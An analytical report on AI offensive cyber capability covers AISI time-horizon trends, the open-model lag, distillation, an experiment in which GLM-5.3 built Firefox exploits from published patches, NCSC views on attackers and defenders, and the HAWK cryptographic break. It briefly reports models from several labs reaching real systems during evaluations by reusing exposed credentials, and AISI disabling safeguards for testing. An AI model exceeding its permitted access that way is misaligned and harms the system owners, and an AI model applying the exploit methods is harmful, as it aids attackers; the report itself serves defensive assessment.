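A lag in months shows how much time defenders have, but the size of the gap in ability depends on how fast the best models are improving. AISI measures this improvement with time horizons. It estimates how long each of its tasks would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

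In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, for the period since late 2024. Leaving out any single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than the trend predicted, but AISI could not say whether progress had sped up again. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, so the tests were too easy to show where it would start to fail. AISI also limited how much text each model could process per task, which makes the results comparable over time but understates what the models can do.

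In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. If both kinds of model improve at the same rate,

ratio of task lengths = 2^(lag / doubling time)

The table gives this ratio, which is how many times longer a task the closed models can handle. The last column is hypothetical.

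| Lag of open models | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 7 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| 10 months | 2.4 | 4.4 | 10.1 |

If the doubling time has stayed at 4.7 months, the closed models' lead in task length has shrunk from about 2.4–4.4 times to 1.8–2.8 times. But if the doubling time has fallen to three months, the lead is now 2.5–5.0 times, about as large as in 2025. In that case, a defender could have less time to prepare but about the same advantage over current attackers.

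The lag depends on the test. In July the open model GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on the ranges, which require a long sequence of correct steps. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. Open models were also cheaper to run. One long attempt at a range cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models and $46 with GLM-5.2.

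Closed models also kept improving while the open ones caught up. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved its hardest range in every completed run. That range has stronger security controls, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every attempt. AISI switched off the models' safeguards for the test, so it measures their capabilities rather than what a customer could get them to do.

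As with trading signals, a developer can stay ahead even if each model's advantage is brief. Each Mythos model gives defenders about five months before an open model matches it. If defenders also get the next model first, they can keep that lead indefinitely. But an attacker with a five-month-old model can still exploit any unpatched flaw the model can find, so the lead is little help to a defender who takes six months to patch.

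### Whether blocking distillation would lengthen it

Developers of closed models might be able to lengthen the head start by detecting and blocking accounts that collect their models' outputs to train other models, a practice called distillation. This would help if open models catch up mainly through distillation, but would achieve little if their developers reach the same abilities through their own research.

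A White House memorandum of April 2026 claimed that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied the next day that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was, citing GLM-5.1's cyber abilities as an example. AISI's later results support him, because Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on new ranges, where copying answers to well-known benchmarks would not have helped.

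It is harder to establish how much distillation contributed to narrowing the gap. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) quotes one US official who considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

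GLM-5.3 suggests that a developer can gain a lot without distillation. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai further trained its previous model on a larger and more varied set of practice tasks, rewarding it for finding security flaws. The model's skill at building attacks rose much more than Z.ai had intended. Z.ai has not disclosed the training data, so distillation could still have played a part. But Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public since April, which would have made its outputs hard to collect, and the restriction extended the head start by only months.

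### Days to attack, weeks to patch

When a software maker publishes a fix for a flaw, attackers can study the change to learn what was wrong and target users who haven't installed it yet. The period between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' computers is called the patch gap, and it is more dangerous when attackers can work quickly.

Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's open code before it ships them. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could use these fixes to build working attacks in an offline copy of the Firefox environment. They gave the model up to 48 hours for each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information available on the release date. It produced a working attack on all six. The fastest took 12 hours, and each cost about $1,000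 in computing.

Firefox now ships an update every week. An attacker who starts on release day and needs two days to develop an attack has at least five days to use it before the next update, and longer against people who install that update late. Daily updates would defeat that attacker, but not always one who needs only 12 hours.

Setting up the experiment took skilled people and over $100,000, so a first attack would cost more than $1,000. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about the same total spending, but the researchers think a more capable model might succeed. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a second, previously unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so the same approach should now be harder.

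Other defenders are much slower than Mozilla. Even Anthropic's optimistic average for open-source projects is two weeks, seven times as long as GLM-5.3 needed. By convention, people who discover a flaw wait 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so that users have time to update. The 45-day wait protects users much less if an attacker can work out the flaw from the patch in two days.

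These times come from an experiment, so they show what an attacker could do with an open model but don't measure how often attackers did it. Ament and colleagues make no claim about which side benefits overall.

### Why attackers may find AI easier to use

Patching is slow partly because a patch can break something. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026) that AI will therefore help attackers more than defenders for now. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his argument in detail.

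He argues first that an attacker's tool gets a clear signal of success, because the attack either works or doesn't, and automated systems are good at pursuing that kind of goal. A defender's tool often has no such signal, since a quiet network may be secure or may contain an intruder nobody has noticed. His second point is that a failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, while a defender's mistakes affect systems that people are using. A bad firewall rule can stop a business from working, which may look much like an attack to the company's directors, although they can complain to the defender and not to an attacker.

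An attacker's tool that works once in 1,000 attempts is useful because the attacker can keep trying. A defender's tool that takes 1,000 actions a week and is right 999 times out of 1,000 causes an average of one failure a week, which few companies would accept even if it stopped every intruder. So a person has to approve each important action, which limits the defence to human speed.

GLM-5.3's training supports the first part of Chismon's argument, since rewarding the model for finding flaws was enough to make it much better at building attacks. But a clear signal also helps defenders find flaws in their own code. They can check whether a reported bug is real, and nine in ten of the serious bugs Mythos Preview reported were. A software maker can also test a patch on a copy before releasing it. Chismon's argument is therefore strongest for changes to live networks and weakest for work like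 Project Glasswing's.

Chismon suggests that defenders start with low-risk uses of AI, such as summarising reports of new threats for human analysts, and judge each automated action by how much it could affect and whether someone could undo it. Cutting one laptop off from the network for ten minutes is easier to hand over to a machine than rewriting the rules for a hospital. The NCSC is planning a national system of defensive agents. Computer Weekly describes "red" agents that would look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that would defend against them, without necessarily needing a person to step in. Chismon acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out how to make such actions safe enough.

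### The case for defenders

Defenders know their own networks and can change them. A company can remove a program it doesn't need, separate its payroll from its website, or require a second proof of identity at every login. Each of these can stop attacks that depend on flaws nobody has found yet. In *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, AISI and the NCSC propose using AI to harden networks in this way, detect and investigate threats, and automate part of the response. They argue that organisations that prepare now can keep an advantage as models improve.

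AISI's attack results also leave out much of what a defender can do. As of July, its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model that completes a range might be caught halfway through on a real network. Zero Energy is a harder test in some respects, and models now solve it, but a score on a fixed range still measures an attacker against a defender that does not adapt.

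A fix can also last, because once users install a patch, everyone who was secretly relying on that flaw loses it at the same time. RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a commentary by Aybars Tuncdogan for a British defence think tank, cites research finding that attacks on secret flaws have stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years after discovery. If these attacks stopped working at a constant rate, only about 6% would be lost in five months. Finding and fixing hundreds of old flaws in one browser could eliminate far more of an attacker's collection than that. The effect depends on whether attackers had found the same flaws, which the counts of fixes do not show.

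Tuncdogan expects the transition to be the most dangerous period. When automated hacking tools spread in the 2000s, attackers used them, but defenders also used them to test their own systems, and the two sides came to compete on skills that the tools lacked. He expects this to happen again. The precedent is encouraging, but defenders had longer to adjust then because the tools did not improve severalfold in a year.

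Martin reports that by September 2026, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. This is the best evidence so far in defenders' favor, and it counts against the strongest predictions of harm from the first Mythos models and their closed rivals.

It is much weaker evidence about open models, because GLM-5.3's weights had been available for only a few weeks. Attackers also need time to adopt new tools, as the spammers with outdated software did, and victims can take months to notice an intrusion. Patches would not stop every AI attack either. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. By December, the NCSC's latest warning was titled *A major step change in AI's offensive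 cyber capability demands a response*.

### HAWK: a fixed design meets a stronger analyst

Some defences can't adapt once people rely on them. A digital signature scheme is a mathematical method for proving who sent a message, and the sender and recipient have to use the same method. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant signatures. Its designers had published it so that other experts could look for weaknesses, and it had survived two years of review.

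In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Finding it took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the work of breaking a key, so a drop from 128 bits to 64 cuts that work by a factor of about 18 billion billion. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

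Comparing two years with 60 hours exaggerates the difference in effort, since the reviewers were not working on HAWK full time. Anthropic also had more reason to announce a success than a failed attempt on another scheme, so one case cannot show how many reviewed designs would be broken. HAWK does show that whether a design survives expert review depends on the experts and methods of the time. Similarly, KataGo's record against professionals was little evidence of how it would fare against an opponent that could search in a different way.

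HAWK's weakness was also found before anyone had deployed the scheme, by an analyst who wanted to report it, so the designers could withdraw it without leaving anyone exposed. If banks and browsers had already adopted HAWK, they would have had to replace it on every device, and an attacker who found the weakness first could have forged signatures until they finished.
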